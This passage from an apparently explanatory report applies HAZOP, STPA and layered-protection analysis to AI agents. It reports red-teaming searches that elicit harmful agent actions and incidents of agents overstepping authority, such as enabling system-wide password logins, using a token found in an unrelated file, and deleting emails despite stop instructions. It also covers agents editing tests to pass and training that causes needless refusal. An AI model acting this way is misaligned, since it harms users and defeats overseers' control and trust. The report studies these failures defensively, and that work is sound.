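For example, one task was to create a computer account with limited access. After a subtle change to the wording, the agent turned on password logins for the whole system, which made every account easier to attack.

The researchers generated 361 starting points from 66 tasks. The table gives the share of these from which AutoElicit, using GPT-5 to revise the instructions, obtained harmful behaviour.

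| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (a sample of 60 in each group) | 85.0% | 86.7% |

For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five ordinary runs. A team that tested those tasks a few times would have had no reason for concern.

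These percentages do not measure how often the agents cause harm in normal use, because AutoElicit keeps searching until it finds a wording that works. The automatic judge also counted some failures as successes, and people who checked a sample of the successes confirmed only 79.5%. The judge made this mistake more often in one group of severe operating-system cases, where human checks lowered the success rate for Opus 4.5 from 93.3% to 56.7%.

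Some of the confirmed cases also produced harmful behaviour in other models. Jones and colleagues tried 117 of the altered instructions on seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions produced harmful behaviour at least once. A company could therefore reuse cases found on one model as a first test of the next.

Chen, Wei and colleagues developed a related system for coding agents. It keeps the original test of whether the agent completed the task and adds a second program that checks for one particular harm. The system had up to five attempts per task to find a case in which the agent passed the original test and also caused the harm. It succeeded for 64.1% or 70.6% of the combinations of task and agent, depending on which model proposed the changes. It succeeded on the first attempt for only 16.1% and 21.1%, so feedback from the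 agent's behavior helped. A HAZOP meeting has no such feedback unless someone runs the agent between sessions.

The search produced 1,046 cases, but some of them are not real hazards. Models scored the cases for quality, and people checked 25 of the 150 highest-scoring cases and 25 of the 150 lowest-scoring. They judged 84% of the first sample valid and 8% of the second. The researchers kept the 150 highest-scoring cases as a benchmark and ran four stronger models on it. On average, the models completed the task in 95.1% of cases. They completed it but caused the harm in 58.2% of all cases, and completed it without the harm in 37.0%.

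Automated elicitation can also miss deviations. AutoElicit starts with a harm that a model proposes, partly from templates, so it may never look for a kind of harm that the templates and the model both omit. It also leaves out simple slips, such as clicking Delete instead of Save, which a HAZOP would include. The second system examines only the final state of the computer, so it would miss an agent that made a private folder public and then private again before finishing.

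A search that finds no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. After 300 independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that does 10,000 tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day. The 1% limit also applies only to tasks like the ones tested.

The two methods work well together because elicitation is good at finding specific examples of the classes of deviation that a HAZOP names. The team could give the system each important cell of the worksheet as a harm to look for, then add what the system finds to the worksheet. If the team wants to estimate how much it has missed, it should first run a separate search that does not use the worksheet. Otherwise the overlap between the two lists will be artificially high.

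### Which agents the method suits

The fit depends mainly on how many decisions the designers have left to the agent.

| Type of agent | What the team can list | What it is likely to miss | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Every step, its order and its permitted outputs | Unusual content within a step | Good |
| A few narrow tools | Every tool and most important misuses | Unexpected sequences and free text | Fair |
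| Command line and web access | The systems and accounts within reach | Most of the means the agent could use | Poor for listing means; useful for setting boundaries |

In a fixed workflow, ordinary software decides the order of the steps and the model does the work within each step. The model might read an invoice and extract the amount, and the software then asks a manager to approve the payment. The model cannot skip the approval or invent another step, so the system resembles a batch process in a plant. The team still has to consider a wrong amount or account number, but it can find both quickly using the guidewords.

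The calendar agent has a few narrow tools, so a team can examine each tool and the most worrying pairs of deviations in a few days. The team should still expect unexpected deviations in the order of the calls and in anything the agent writes, so automated elicitation is worth the extra effort if a mistake could do serious harm.

The matrix becomes misleading for a general agent. A command line counts as one tool, but its argument can be any program. It gets 56 cells, as many as a tool that only lists calendar events. The cell for OTHER THAN and "arguments" therefore has to cover almost everything the computer can do, and web access extends that range to other people's computers. A team could fill in all 56 cells and still have examined only a tiny part of what the agent might try.

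The study can still be useful if the team concentrates on what the agent can reach. The team can list the accounts, credentials, files and outside services, and ask what would happen if the agent used each one wrongly. At PocketOS, the team could have asked what the token in the unrelated file could delete, and would not have needed to predict why an agent would use it. If the company instead runs the agent in a disposable copy of the system, with no live credentials and no route to the internet, the team only needs to examine the ways anything could get out of the copy, which is a much shorter list.

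## From hazards to enforced limits, and the comparison with STPA

A team that finds a dangerous deviation still has to turn it into a limit that software can enforce. Doshi and colleagues did this for the calendar agent using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which produces constraints on what each part of a system may do. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who treats safety as a property of the whole system, developed STPA as an alternative to older methods, including HAZOP.

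STPA assumes that an accident can happen even when nothing has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front during a test and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software could substitute a different missile if the chosen one was in a bad position. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot had followed the test plan, and the software had worked as its engineers intended.

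### The steps of STPA

The analysts first list the **losses**, the outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. For the calendar agent, these might be a leak of private information or a missed meeting. The analysts then describe the **hazards**, the system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. One hazard is an email containing private details that its recipient should not have. Reversing this hazard gives a first, general constraint that emails must not contain private details their recipients should not have.

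Next, the analysts draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller sends commands, called control actions, and receives feedback. The user controls the agent by giving it tasks and answering its questions. The agent controls the calendar and the outgoing email through its tool calls, and the calendar returns lists of events.

The analysts then go through every control action and consider four ways it could be unsafe:

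- The controller does not give the command when the system needs it.
- The controller gives the command, and this causes a hazard.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

They write each **unsafe control action** as a sentence with five parts. JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), advice from a Japanese embedded-systems association, lists these as the controller, whether it gives the command, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. In one example, an aircraft's automatic brake gives a brake command during a normal takeoff. The same command would be safe after landing, so the sentence must include the context.

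Finally, the analysts write **loss scenarios**, which explain why a controller might take the unsafe action or why a safe command might not have its intended effect. Common causes are missing or late feedback and a controller's mistaken picture of the system. The analysts then derive a more specific constraint from each scenario.

### One tool call under both methods

Suppose the calendar agent has moved the meeting to three o'clock and now has to email Bob. The table lists the unsafe control actions for that email next to the closest cells in the HAZOP matrix.

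| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Nearest HAZOP cell |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The meeting has moved and the agent sends Bob nothing | PART OF + tool chosen |
| Given, and causes a hazard | The agent emails Bob while its input contains details of the medical appointment, and includes them | AS WELL AS + data passed on |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent emails Bob before the calendar has accepted the change | REVERSE + order and timing |
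| Stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply to a single email | – |

The two methods produce much the same list, but STPA helps more with the causes. The control structure shows that the user approved the new time but never saw the text of the email, so the user's approval controlled the first tool call but not the second. A HAZOP team could also notice this missing feedback, but nothing in the worksheet would direct the team to it.

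STPA can also reveal hazards that involve no departure from the design intent. Suppose Bob has a similar agent, and three o'clock clashes with another of his appointments. His agent moves the meeting back to noon, the user's agent moves it to three again, and each change sends everyone another email, even though both agents are working as intended. A team would probably see the problem if it drew both agents as controllers of the same event, but would miss it if it left Bob's agent out of the diagram.

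HAZOP is better than STPA at separating the unintended means. In STPA, the single category "given, and causes a hazard" covers the zero-minute meeting, the use of Bob's account and the move to the wrong day. In a HAZOP, the seven attributes of a tool call lead a team to consider these separately. STPA also starts from losses. If the agent used Bob's account without harming anyone, a team that had listed only leaks and missed meetings as losses would have no reason to record the action. In a HAZOP, the action is a deviation because the design intent does not allow it.

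### The argument against HAZOP

Leveson and Thomas group HAZOP with methods that explain accidents as chains of events, although in HAZOP the events are deviations instead of failures. They argue that analysing a system in pieces works only if each piece behaves the same alone as it does with the others, and if there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions. An agent does not meet these conditions, because the result of each tool call goes back into the model's input and can affect every later call.

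*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the argument to the most capable AI models. The companies that build these models have published safety frameworks, which mention expert workshops and forecasting but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius recommends STPA over HAZOP and FMEA because they split a complex system into components and miss what emerges from the interactions between them.

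The demonstration concerns an agent that does research work inside an AI company. Mylius listed 14 people, teams, programs and other entities involved, along with six possible losses and 18 hazards. One control action was the developers' decision to shut the agent down. They could leave it running when it leaked data, shut it down when it had not, act too late, or keep it shut down long after they had dealt with the problem.

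This shows that an analyst can apply STPA to such a system, but not that STPA would find more than HAZOP. Mylius ran no HAZOP for comparison and concluded only that STPA can find causes that *unstructured* methods may miss. Mylius also took the hazards from an existing threat model and traced the causes of only four unsafe control actions.

Mylius also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They identified defects, and doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but the judgement was made after the incidents.

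HAZOP's nodes do not have to be components, which weakens the objection. Guiochet used messages between a robot and a person as nodes, and a tool call is also an interaction. But a team still examines one node at a time, so it could examine every message and still miss a hazard that depends on several of them.

### Studies that used both methods

According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison made so far STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases, they write, there had been an accident the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. They cite presentations at MIT workshops for some of these comparisons.

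Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, point out that the handbook gives no direct references for these claims. Their own comparison found a much smaller difference. They studied self-driving carriers that move shipping containers on roads shared with trucks and pedestrians. Three researchers applied STPA and two others applied HAZOP to the same description of the system, and the two analyses took about the same amount of time.

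The teams found mostly similar scenarios because many of the hazards involved late or out-of-order commands, which both methods have words for. STPA better helped teams consider the surroundings, whether a command had taken effect, and cases where the system worked as designed but still caused a hazard. HAZOP was easier for newcomers to learn, while STPA's long written statements sometimes hindered group work.

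Heikkilä and colleagues deliberately based the comparison on the participants' experience rather than on counts of hazards. The teams were very small, and they had exchanged some ideas while agreeing on the system's boundaries, which may have made their results more alike. The researchers suggest that STPA complements HAZOP and might eventually replace it, but say the question needs more research.

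Other studies leave the same question open. *Hazard analysis* (Sultana, Okoh and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to the transfer of liquefied natural gas between ships. It also concluded that STPA complements HAZOP, but warned that it covered only one case. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) applied the four methods to a car's automatic emergency brake and judged them with a technology acceptance model, which is designed to explain why people adopt a tool. This evaluation can help a company choose a method its engineers will use, but it cannot show which method misses the fewest hazards.

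*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) covers a robot that holds patients with limited upper-body strength in position during a breast X-ray. The team used SHARD, the software version of HAZOP, for technical and procedural deviations, and STPA for unsafe actions by the patient or the radiographer. They started with 19 requirements, refined existing ones and added seven more. These numbers cannot be used to judge which method is better, because the team applied each one to a different part of the problem.

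One change shows that a requirement can be hazardous. The first version required the robot to respond to the radiographer's commands in under a second. SHARD showed that a fast response could be dangerous if the patient was not ready. In the revised version, the robot carries out a command only after it has finished starting up, the patient's posture is valid and the patient is ready. The one-second limit applies from then on. A developer who wants an agent to act quickly on requests could make the same correction.

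It would be hard to count fairly what each method finds. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that it is hard to tell whether a method finds every cause of a hazard. To compare standard STPA with an extended version, it suggests giving each to a separate group, then comparing how many unsafe control actions and loss scenarios the groups find and how much effort they need. The same design would work for HAZOP and STPA. But a longer list is not necessarily better, as Guiochet's box-carrying robot example showed, so judges would also have to check how many entries were real hazards.

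Software can at least prevent analysts from skipping a category. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that takes every control action of every controller and creates a slot for each of the four kinds of unsafe action. A language model must fill each slot or explain why that kind does not apply. However, the model also drafts the control structure, and a controller that it leaves out gets no slots. HAZOP has the same weakness when an attribute is missing.

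### Rules for the calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues adapted the early steps of STPA to agents. They began with everyone the calendar agent affects, including the people invited to a meeting, and considered what each of them values. The user values privacy, so one loss is the leak of private information. The other people value timely notice, so another loss is a delay in hearing about a change. The researchers then looked for behaviour that could cause each loss and wrote two requirements:

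- Emails about an event include only its essential details, and no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies everyone else who is attending.

A model could interpret "essential" or "promptly" in many ways, so software cannot check these requirements as written. Doshi and colleagues turned them into two stricter rules.

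The first rule controls where data can go. The details of an event are private and must be hidden from anyone who is not attending it, so an email must leave out anything its recipient may not see. The agent can tell Bob the new time of the work meeting, which he is attending, but cannot tell him about the medical appointment, which he is not attending. Anything the agent derives from private information is at least as private as the original, so the agent also cannot describe the appointment to Bob as "a health matter".

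The second rule controls the order of tool calls. The agent must send one email to every attendee directly after each change to an event.

The software that intercepts each call would apply these rules in four tiers.

| Tier | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the call | Private details would go into an email |
| Require | Makes sure that the call happens | One email to each person after a meeting moves |
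| Allow | Lets the call go ahead without asking | The first such email to each person |
| Confirm | Asks the user | The user may want to share a private detail |

Blocking is the easiest of these to enforce, because the software can refuse a forbidden email when the model requests it. When the model fails to request a required email, there is nothing to refuse, so the software would have to hold back the agent's other calls until the email goes out, or send the email itself.

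The rules can also conflict. A very cautious developer could block all emails once the agent has listed the user's events, since the model's input may then contain private details. But the agent has to list the events to find the clash, and the other rule requires it to send emails after moving a meeting. Under both rules, it could not move any meeting it had found this way. Doshi and colleagues suggest a more flexible option: removing unrelated events from the model's input before it writes the email. The model could then give Bob the new time without having the appointment in its input.

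Neither rule would stop the agent from cutting the meeting to zero minutes, because it could do so while emailing everyone promptly and revealing nothing private. The HAZOP design intent for this task already rules out that change, and a developer could add the same limit as a third rule. HAZOP and STPA are therefore more useful together, at least for this agent.

### What the Alloy check guarantees

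Doshi and colleagues tested the approach in Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. Their model contains the tools, the steps of a run and the messages that pass between them, with labels for whether each message is private and whether it is trustworthy. They defined a leak as private data reaching a tool that should not receive it. Alloy's analyser then searched for a leak in all possible sequences of steps up to a fixed size.

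It quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an outgoing email when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in force. It also confirmed that the agent could still do useful work under the rules, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants. This check matters because rules that blocked every call would also prevent every leak.

The result is stronger than a test that runs the agent many times, because the analyser examines every sequence within the limit, including very unlikely ones. But it cannot rule out a leak that needs a longer sequence. It also covers only the tools in the model, so a developer who gives the agent a new tool for sharing files would need to add it to the model and run the check again.

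The labels are probably the weakest part. If the calendar marks a medical appointment as public, the agent can email the appointment's title to Bob without breaking a rule. The Model Context Protocol currently makes such information about tools optional and advises developers not to trust it. Doshi and colleagues would require each tool to have labels for what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A tool could also mark data as "unsure", and the software would then ask the user. Somebody would still have to check the labels on tools from outside the company.

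The check also counts a transfer as acceptable once the user confirms it. It can show that no private detail leaves without confirmation, but not that the user read the message before approving it. The researchers checked a model of the design, not a running agent, and had not yet built the software that would intercept real calls.

These conditions are easier to meet for an agent with one job, which is another reason Doshi and colleagues prefer narrow agents. A developer can list three tools and label the data they handle, but could hardly do the same for an agent that writes and runs its own programs. The researchers accept that their rules make an agent less autonomous and less useful. They think companies should not use agents at all in some high-stakes settings.

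### Why safeguards must be independent

A company will usually want more than one safeguard, in case the first one fails. Engineers estimate the combined effect with layers of protection analysis (LOPA). They multiply how often a dangerous event begins by each layer's probability of failure. This is correct only if the layers fail independently.

Chambers applied LOPA to the self-driving factory vehicle. In one scenario, gradual changes in the vehicle's surroundings make the AI system less accurate, and a navigation error leads to a collision. Chambers assumed that such an error happens once every ten years (0.1 times a year) and listed four layers of protection.

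| Layer | Probability of failure | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects its own abnormal behaviour and enters a safe state | 0.1 | It may share the main AI system's faults if both learned from similar data |
| An operator overrides the vehicle remotely | 0.1 | The operator may be tired or slow to respond |
| A separate lidar system avoids the collision | 0.01 | Chambers expects its different sensor and design to reduce shared faults |
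| Someone presses a hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 | It does not depend on the AI software but does need a person |

The estimated frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ a year, or one collision in a million years. This is a tenth of the target of 10⁻⁵. But if the first layer tends to fail at the same time as the main AI system, the company should not count that layer. The estimate then rises to 10⁻⁵, which only just meets the target.

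The second and fourth layers might not be independent either, since both need somebody to notice the danger. If the same distracted operator is responsible for both, they provide little more protection than one layer. Counting them as one layer, and still leaving out the first, raises the frequency to 10⁻⁴, ten times the target. The lidar's independence also needs checking, because the vehicle's main AI system uses lidar to navigate.

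It is easy to make the same mistake with an agent by counting an instruction in the prompt, a self-check by the model and a review by a second copy of the model as three layers. If the model does not recognise the title of an appointment as medical, all three may fail on the same email. A rule that relies on a label from the calendar does not depend on the model recognising the title, although it would fail if the label were wrong.

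Agents also meet dangerous situations far more often than once in ten years. Suppose a company's agents draft ten emails a day that contain private details, or 3,650 a year. Three independent checks that each miss one in ten would let through about four emails a year. If two of the checks always missed the same emails, about 37 would get through. These figures are invented. A real estimate would need failure rates measured on the agent itself and would have to allow for an agent that tries again after a refusal.

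### Fresh authorization when the task changes

A user gives permission for a particular task, but the task can change while the agent is working. Soto (2026) argues in *When One Task Becomes Another* that an agent can keep a legitimate goal and still find workarounds that exceed its original authority. Soto proposes requiring new authorization whenever the task changes significantly. The surrounding system would decide whether to permit the new action, because the agent's pursuit of the goal should not be enough to authorize it.

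In STPA terms, permission is a control action. The fourth kind of unsafe action applies to it, though it did not apply to an email, because a permission can last too long. In one of Mylius's examples, an agent keeps access to data that its task no longer requires.

A loss of memory is another reason to check again. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, recommends treating an agent as starting a new session whenever the harness clears or condenses its earlier conversation. The harness should reload the task and its limits before the agent can use another tool. Zava quotes an OpenAI report from October 2026 about an agent that lost its context partway through a task. The agent began an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to a message, but never ran them. Reloading the limits might also have protected Summer Yue's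 inbox, because her instruction to wait was lost when the conversation was condensed. Similarly, the breast-screening robot must repeat its checks after an interruption or an unexpected movement by the patient.

The harness needs a way to detect that the task has changed. It cannot rely on the agent to report this, because an agent that treats a workaround as part of the original task would report nothing. It could check for signs such as the first use of a new credential, the first change after a series of read-only calls, or an action on something that belongs to another person. The PocketOS agent would have shown the first sign when it used a token from an unrelated file, and the gym agent would have shown the third when it tried to cancel a stranger's place.

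Some of this is already available in commercial products. *1Password limits AI agent access with task-based verification* (Anthony, 2026) describes the company's system, which ties an agent's access to checks on each task and grants permissions only when the agent needs them. The system also keeps credentials outside the model, so the agent cannot reuse a password for another purpose.

A developer still has to decide how many signs should count. Too many would lead back to approval out of habit, while too few would let the agent move far from the original task without a check. The calendar agent's email to Bob would have passed in any case, because notifying him was part of the task from the start.

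## What makes stopping a safe state

A limit that blocks an agent's next action doesn't determine what happens afterwards. The agent may end its run, which can leave things better or worse than continuing would have. Process engineers face the same problem whenever they design a shutdown.

### Shutdown in a process plant

The IEC (2003) standard for automatic shutdown systems in process plants defines a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", and the definition does not mention stopping. IEC adds that a process may have to pass through several intermediate safe states, and that some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the process.

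Engineers decide in advance what each valve should do if it loses power or compressed air. A fuel valve normally fails closed, which puts out the burner, while a cooling-water valve may need to fail open. Other valves stay in their last position. AIChE's *Can a Fail-Open Valve Fail Closed?* (2020) describes a reactor whose chilled-water valve was supposed to fail open. The linkage that moved the valve broke, and the valve stayed closed. The design allowed for a loss of air or power but not for a broken part.

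In December 2007, an operator at T2 Laboratories in Florida was making a fuel additive in a batch reactor. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), he probably turned off the heating at about 300°F, as the procedure specified. The reaction kept producing heat, and the cooling system failed to control it. At 1:23 pm he had a colleague call the owners about a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor exploded, killing four people and injuring 32. The cooling system had no backup, so one stuck valve or blocked pipe could have disabled it. Earlier procedures had included instructions for a cooling failure, but the current ones did not.

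A nuclear reactor also needs cooling after it stops. Touran (2011) writes that a reactor still gives off about 6–7% of its full power as heat immediately after shutdown. This falls below 1% within a day, but 1% of a large plant's output is still 30 million watts. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically when the earthquake struck in 2011. The tsunami then flooded the emergency generators, and the cooling failed.

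Engineers therefore have to choose a safe state for each hazard. IADC Lexicon's *Safe State*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, warns that a state that is safe for one purpose may make a different accident more likely. For example, closing a valve quickly limits a leak, but closing it too quickly can cause a pressure surge, according to HSE's *Emergency Isolation*. Safe states can also interfere with each other. One of IEC's examples is several vessels releasing gas to the same flare at once, which creates a separate hazard even though each release is safe by itself.

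### The safe state for an agent

The right way for an agent to stop likewise depends on what it has already done.

| Situation | Result of an immediate halt | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| The library refuses to renew a book | Nothing has changed | Stop and tell the user when the book is due |
| The calendar agent has moved a meeting, and then its email tool fails | Bob turns up at the old time | Move the meeting back or get the user to tell Bob, then stop |
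| An agent has paused a company's backups to repair a disk, and the repair fails | The company has no new backups | Restart the backups, then stop |
| An agent is posting private files on a public site | The leak ends, though other work may be half done | Cut off the agent's access immediately |

The last two rows can conflict. If the agent that paused the backups also starts leaking files, cutting off its access stops the leak but prevents it from restarting the backups. A timer outside the agent could solve this by restarting the backups unless the agent keeps renewing the pause. By the same principle, HSE recommends that valves and other devices that carry out a shutdown move to their safe position when they lose power or their control signal.

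Whatever the right state is, the agent can reach it reliably only if several conditions hold. Most have a counterpart in a plant.

| Condition | Counterpart in a plant |
|---|---|
| The agent can recognize that it is blocked | A sensor that detects the danger |
| Its instructions allow it to stop | A written procedure for responding to an alarm |
| It has a channel for stopping | An emergency stop button |
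| Training and grading do not punish stopping | None, because a valve gains nothing by staying open |
| The harness does not restart the run | A trip that stays tripped until someone resets it |
| Outside systems are left consistent | Cooling that continues after shutdown |
| A person receives a usable report | A signal that the trip has acted |

HSE advises engineers to detect failures by measuring them as directly as possible. A sensor on a mixer's shaft won't detect that the blades have fallen off, because the shaft keeps turning. Similarly, an agent that only checks whether its booking request returned an error could miss a failed booking, so it should check that the booking exists.

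One error is rarely enough evidence that a task is impossible. Chen and colleagues, who tested coding agents, defined sufficient evidence separately for each kind of blockage. For a missing software package, the agent had to see the program fail to load it, then try and fail to install or download it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that an agent stop and take a specific recovery step when it lacks a required input, cannot confirm the state of the world, or has no explicit authorization.

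An agent may keep going because nobody has told it that stopping is acceptable. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks in which the user's request left out something that mattered for safety. Telling the agents that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale of 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they lacked information or could not rule out harm raised it by 0.40.

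Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03 under the stricter instruction, but GPT-4o's fell from 1.16 to 0.85. Every task was designed to be risky, so the results are weak evidence of how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon an ordinary task. The models tested are also at least a year old.

The agent needs a way to end its run without claiming success, such as a tool that hands the task to a person. The user also needs a way to stop the agent. IEC normally requires a manual stop that does not depend on the logic unit that makes the automatic decisions. Summer Yue's messages telling her inbox agent to stop had to go through the model that was deleting her emails. A stop button should act on the harness rather than the model.

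**A stopped task should not restart automatically.** HSE says that trips should not reset themselves without a good reason. A harness that reruns every unfinished task would go against this advice. The new run might have no record of why the last one stopped, and it would give the agent another chance to try something unsafe. But a block on a single action can lift by itself, as HSE expects interlocks to do. For example, a rule against booking a class too early can lift when the booking window opens.

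A developer can order an agent's steps so that it can stop after any of them and leave the system in a consistent state. Many agents stopping at once could still cause trouble, just as several vessels venting at once can overload a shared flare. If a shared service fails and 200 agents each send the same engineer a report, the engineer may miss the one saying that backups are paused.

Chen and colleagues say a handover should include what blocked the agent, what it has done and checked so far, what help it needs, and how someone can tell that work may resume. "The email service is down" covers only the first of these. The calendar agent should add that it has moved the meeting to three o'clock, that Bob does not know, and that the user needs to call him.

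### Guidewords applied to stopping

Suppose an agent is moving twelve weekly meetings to a larger room, and the booking service fails after the fifth move. The design intent for stopping might be that the agent tries any permitted fix, leaves every meeting with a room, and tells the user which meetings it has moved.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Retries the booking until its budget runs out | A step limit in the harness |
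| EARLY | Gives up at the first error, when a second attempt would have worked | A few spaced retries before it may stop |
| LATE | Stops only after dozens of failed attempts have locked the user's account | A monitor that counts repeated failures |
| PART OF | Has already given up the old room for all twelve, so seven meetings have no room | Book each new room before giving up the old one |
| REVERSE | Moves the first five meetings back and overwrites a change Bob has made since | Undo a change only if nobody has altered the event |
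| OTHER THAN | Reports that it has moved all twelve | A list of completed moves from the harness's own records |

Some of these safeguards can cause another deviation. A step limit prevents NO, but it may cut the agent off after it gives up one room and before it books the next, which is a PART OF deviation. The harness should reserve a few steps for cleanup, just as the robotic walker reserves enough charge to sit the patient down again. Requiring retries prevents EARLY but makes LATE more likely. The team needs to specify what evidence would justify stopping, because otherwise it can't tell an EARLY stop from a LATE one.

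A PART OF deviation is not always a failure. If a coding agent can fix a bug but cannot run the tests, Chen and colleagues want it to save the fix and report that it is untested. Discarding the fix would leave the system tidier but would not help anyone.

Undoing a change is a new action, and it may need as much checking as the original. REVERSE is easy to overlook because undoing a change sounds cautious. Chen and colleagues' five categories of unsafe request include guessing passwords and disabling tests, but not harmful attempts to undo something.

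### The incentive to stop

The condition about training and grading is the hardest to satisfy because rewarding an agent for stopping can also teach it to give up, as a toy model shows.

Suppose the agent has no permitted route left. Completing the task earns it 1 and stopping earns it s. A workaround completes the task with probability q. With probability d, someone catches the workaround, which costs the agent a penalty L. The workaround is worth q − dL on average, so stopping pays better when

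s > q − dL

If q = 0.3, d = 0.2 and L = 1, the workaround is worth 0.3 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.1, so stopping is the better choice only if s exceeds 0.1. A benchmark that scores unfinished tasks as zero therefore favours the workaround. The agent doesn't have to calculate this, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward.

A developer might set s at 0.15 to leave a margin. But the agent would then also do better by abandoning any legitimate attempt with less than a 15% chance of success. Given 100 tasks with a 10% chance each, it would abandon them all, including about ten it could have completed. When a failed attempt uses few resources and does no harm, the user gains nothing from this caution.

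Catching more workarounds reduces the problem. In the table, q stays at 0.3 and L at 1, and s is just high enough to make stopping worthwhile.

| Chance of catching a workaround (d) | Value of the workaround | Legitimate attempts the agent abandons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | Those with less than a 30% chance |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Those with less than a 20% chance |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | Those with less than a 10% chance |
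| 0.3 | 0 | Almost none |

Blocking workarounds has the same effect. If new limits reduce q from 0.3 to 0.2, the workaround is worth nothing even at the original detection rate. A HAZOP that blocks workarounds therefore reduces the reward a developer has to give an agent for stopping.

Raising the penalty works less well. If a more capable agent's workarounds succeed 80% of the time and d is still 0.2, a penalty of 4 reduces their expected value to zero (0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0). But if the checker also wrongly flags 5% of legitimate attempts, each legitimate attempt loses 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 on average. Even with s at only 0.05, the agent would then abandon legitimate attempts with less than a 25% chance of success.

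In *RLVP* (2026), training an agent with a penalty but no reward for results reduced task success to zero in every run, because the agent could avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

Developers have tried several ways of setting s. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adjusts a fixed reward to control how often a model stops. *TIAR* (2026) examines a common scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which makes abstaining worthwhile when the chance of being right is below 50%. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a search agent a larger reward for refusing harder questions. The reward is one minus the agent's estimated chance of success, less a penalty if it refuses too often. Before that penalty, the agent would receive 0.86 for giving up on a question it had a 14% chance of answering. Such a high reward may suit questions, where a wrong answer can mislead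 someone, but it is too generous when a failed attempt does no harm.

*Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents to recover from tool failures, does not reward stopping correctly. Completing a task earns up to 1, and completing some of the required actions earns at most 0.3. On an impossible task, stopping therefore earns no more than continuing, unless the agent repeats the same call at least four times and loses its reward. The method relies on other rules and practice with impossible tasks to teach the agent to stop.

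Real training can also make a model stop too often. In the toy model, an agent judges each task separately, but a trained model may learn a general habit of stopping. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it for saying "I don't know". When this reward was too high relative to the reward for a correct answer, the model answered at most a fifth of the problems. Before this training, about 70% of its answers had been correct, so it was probably declining many problems it could have solved.

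A more selective approach is to reward stopping only on tasks that are impossible. Suppose a correct stop earns 0.5, a needless one earns nothing, and a legitimate attempt at a possible task has a 14% chance of success, which earns 1. An agent that sees a 10% chance that the task is impossible should try, because it expects about 0.13 from trying and 0.05 from stopping. If more errors raise that chance above about 22%, stopping becomes the better choice. The workaround, still worth 0.1, is never the best option.

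The size of the reward still matters. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the agent would keep trying until the chance reached about 32%, but near that point the workaround would be slightly better than either trying or stopping. The developer also has to know which training tasks are impossible, which is easiest if they build those tasks to be impossible. Training should include similar-looking tasks that are difficult but possible, because otherwise the agent may learn to stop whenever it sees an error message.

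## What agents do when a task cannot be completed

Experiments published in 2026 show that agents usually have enough information to determine that they cannot complete a task, but many continue anyway. The proportion that continue depends heavily on the model, where the agent encounters the rule that blocks it, and whether it has an accepted way to end the task.

### Early tests with impossible tasks

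ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives coding agents tests that contradict the written specification. No honest solution can pass these tests, so a pass means the agent cheated, for instance by editing them. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, summarises the results for GPT-5. An instruction to stop and report the conflict cut cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks in full code repositories. Letting the agent ask a person for help reduced cheating on the repository tasks to 9%.

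In the same year, Shayegani and colleagues tested agents that operate a computer through its screen on the BLIND-ACT benchmark. On average, the nine models tested pursued the goal blindly in about 81% of cases. Only one of the benchmark's three groups of tasks had contradictory or infeasible goals, so this figure also covers other kinds of tasks.

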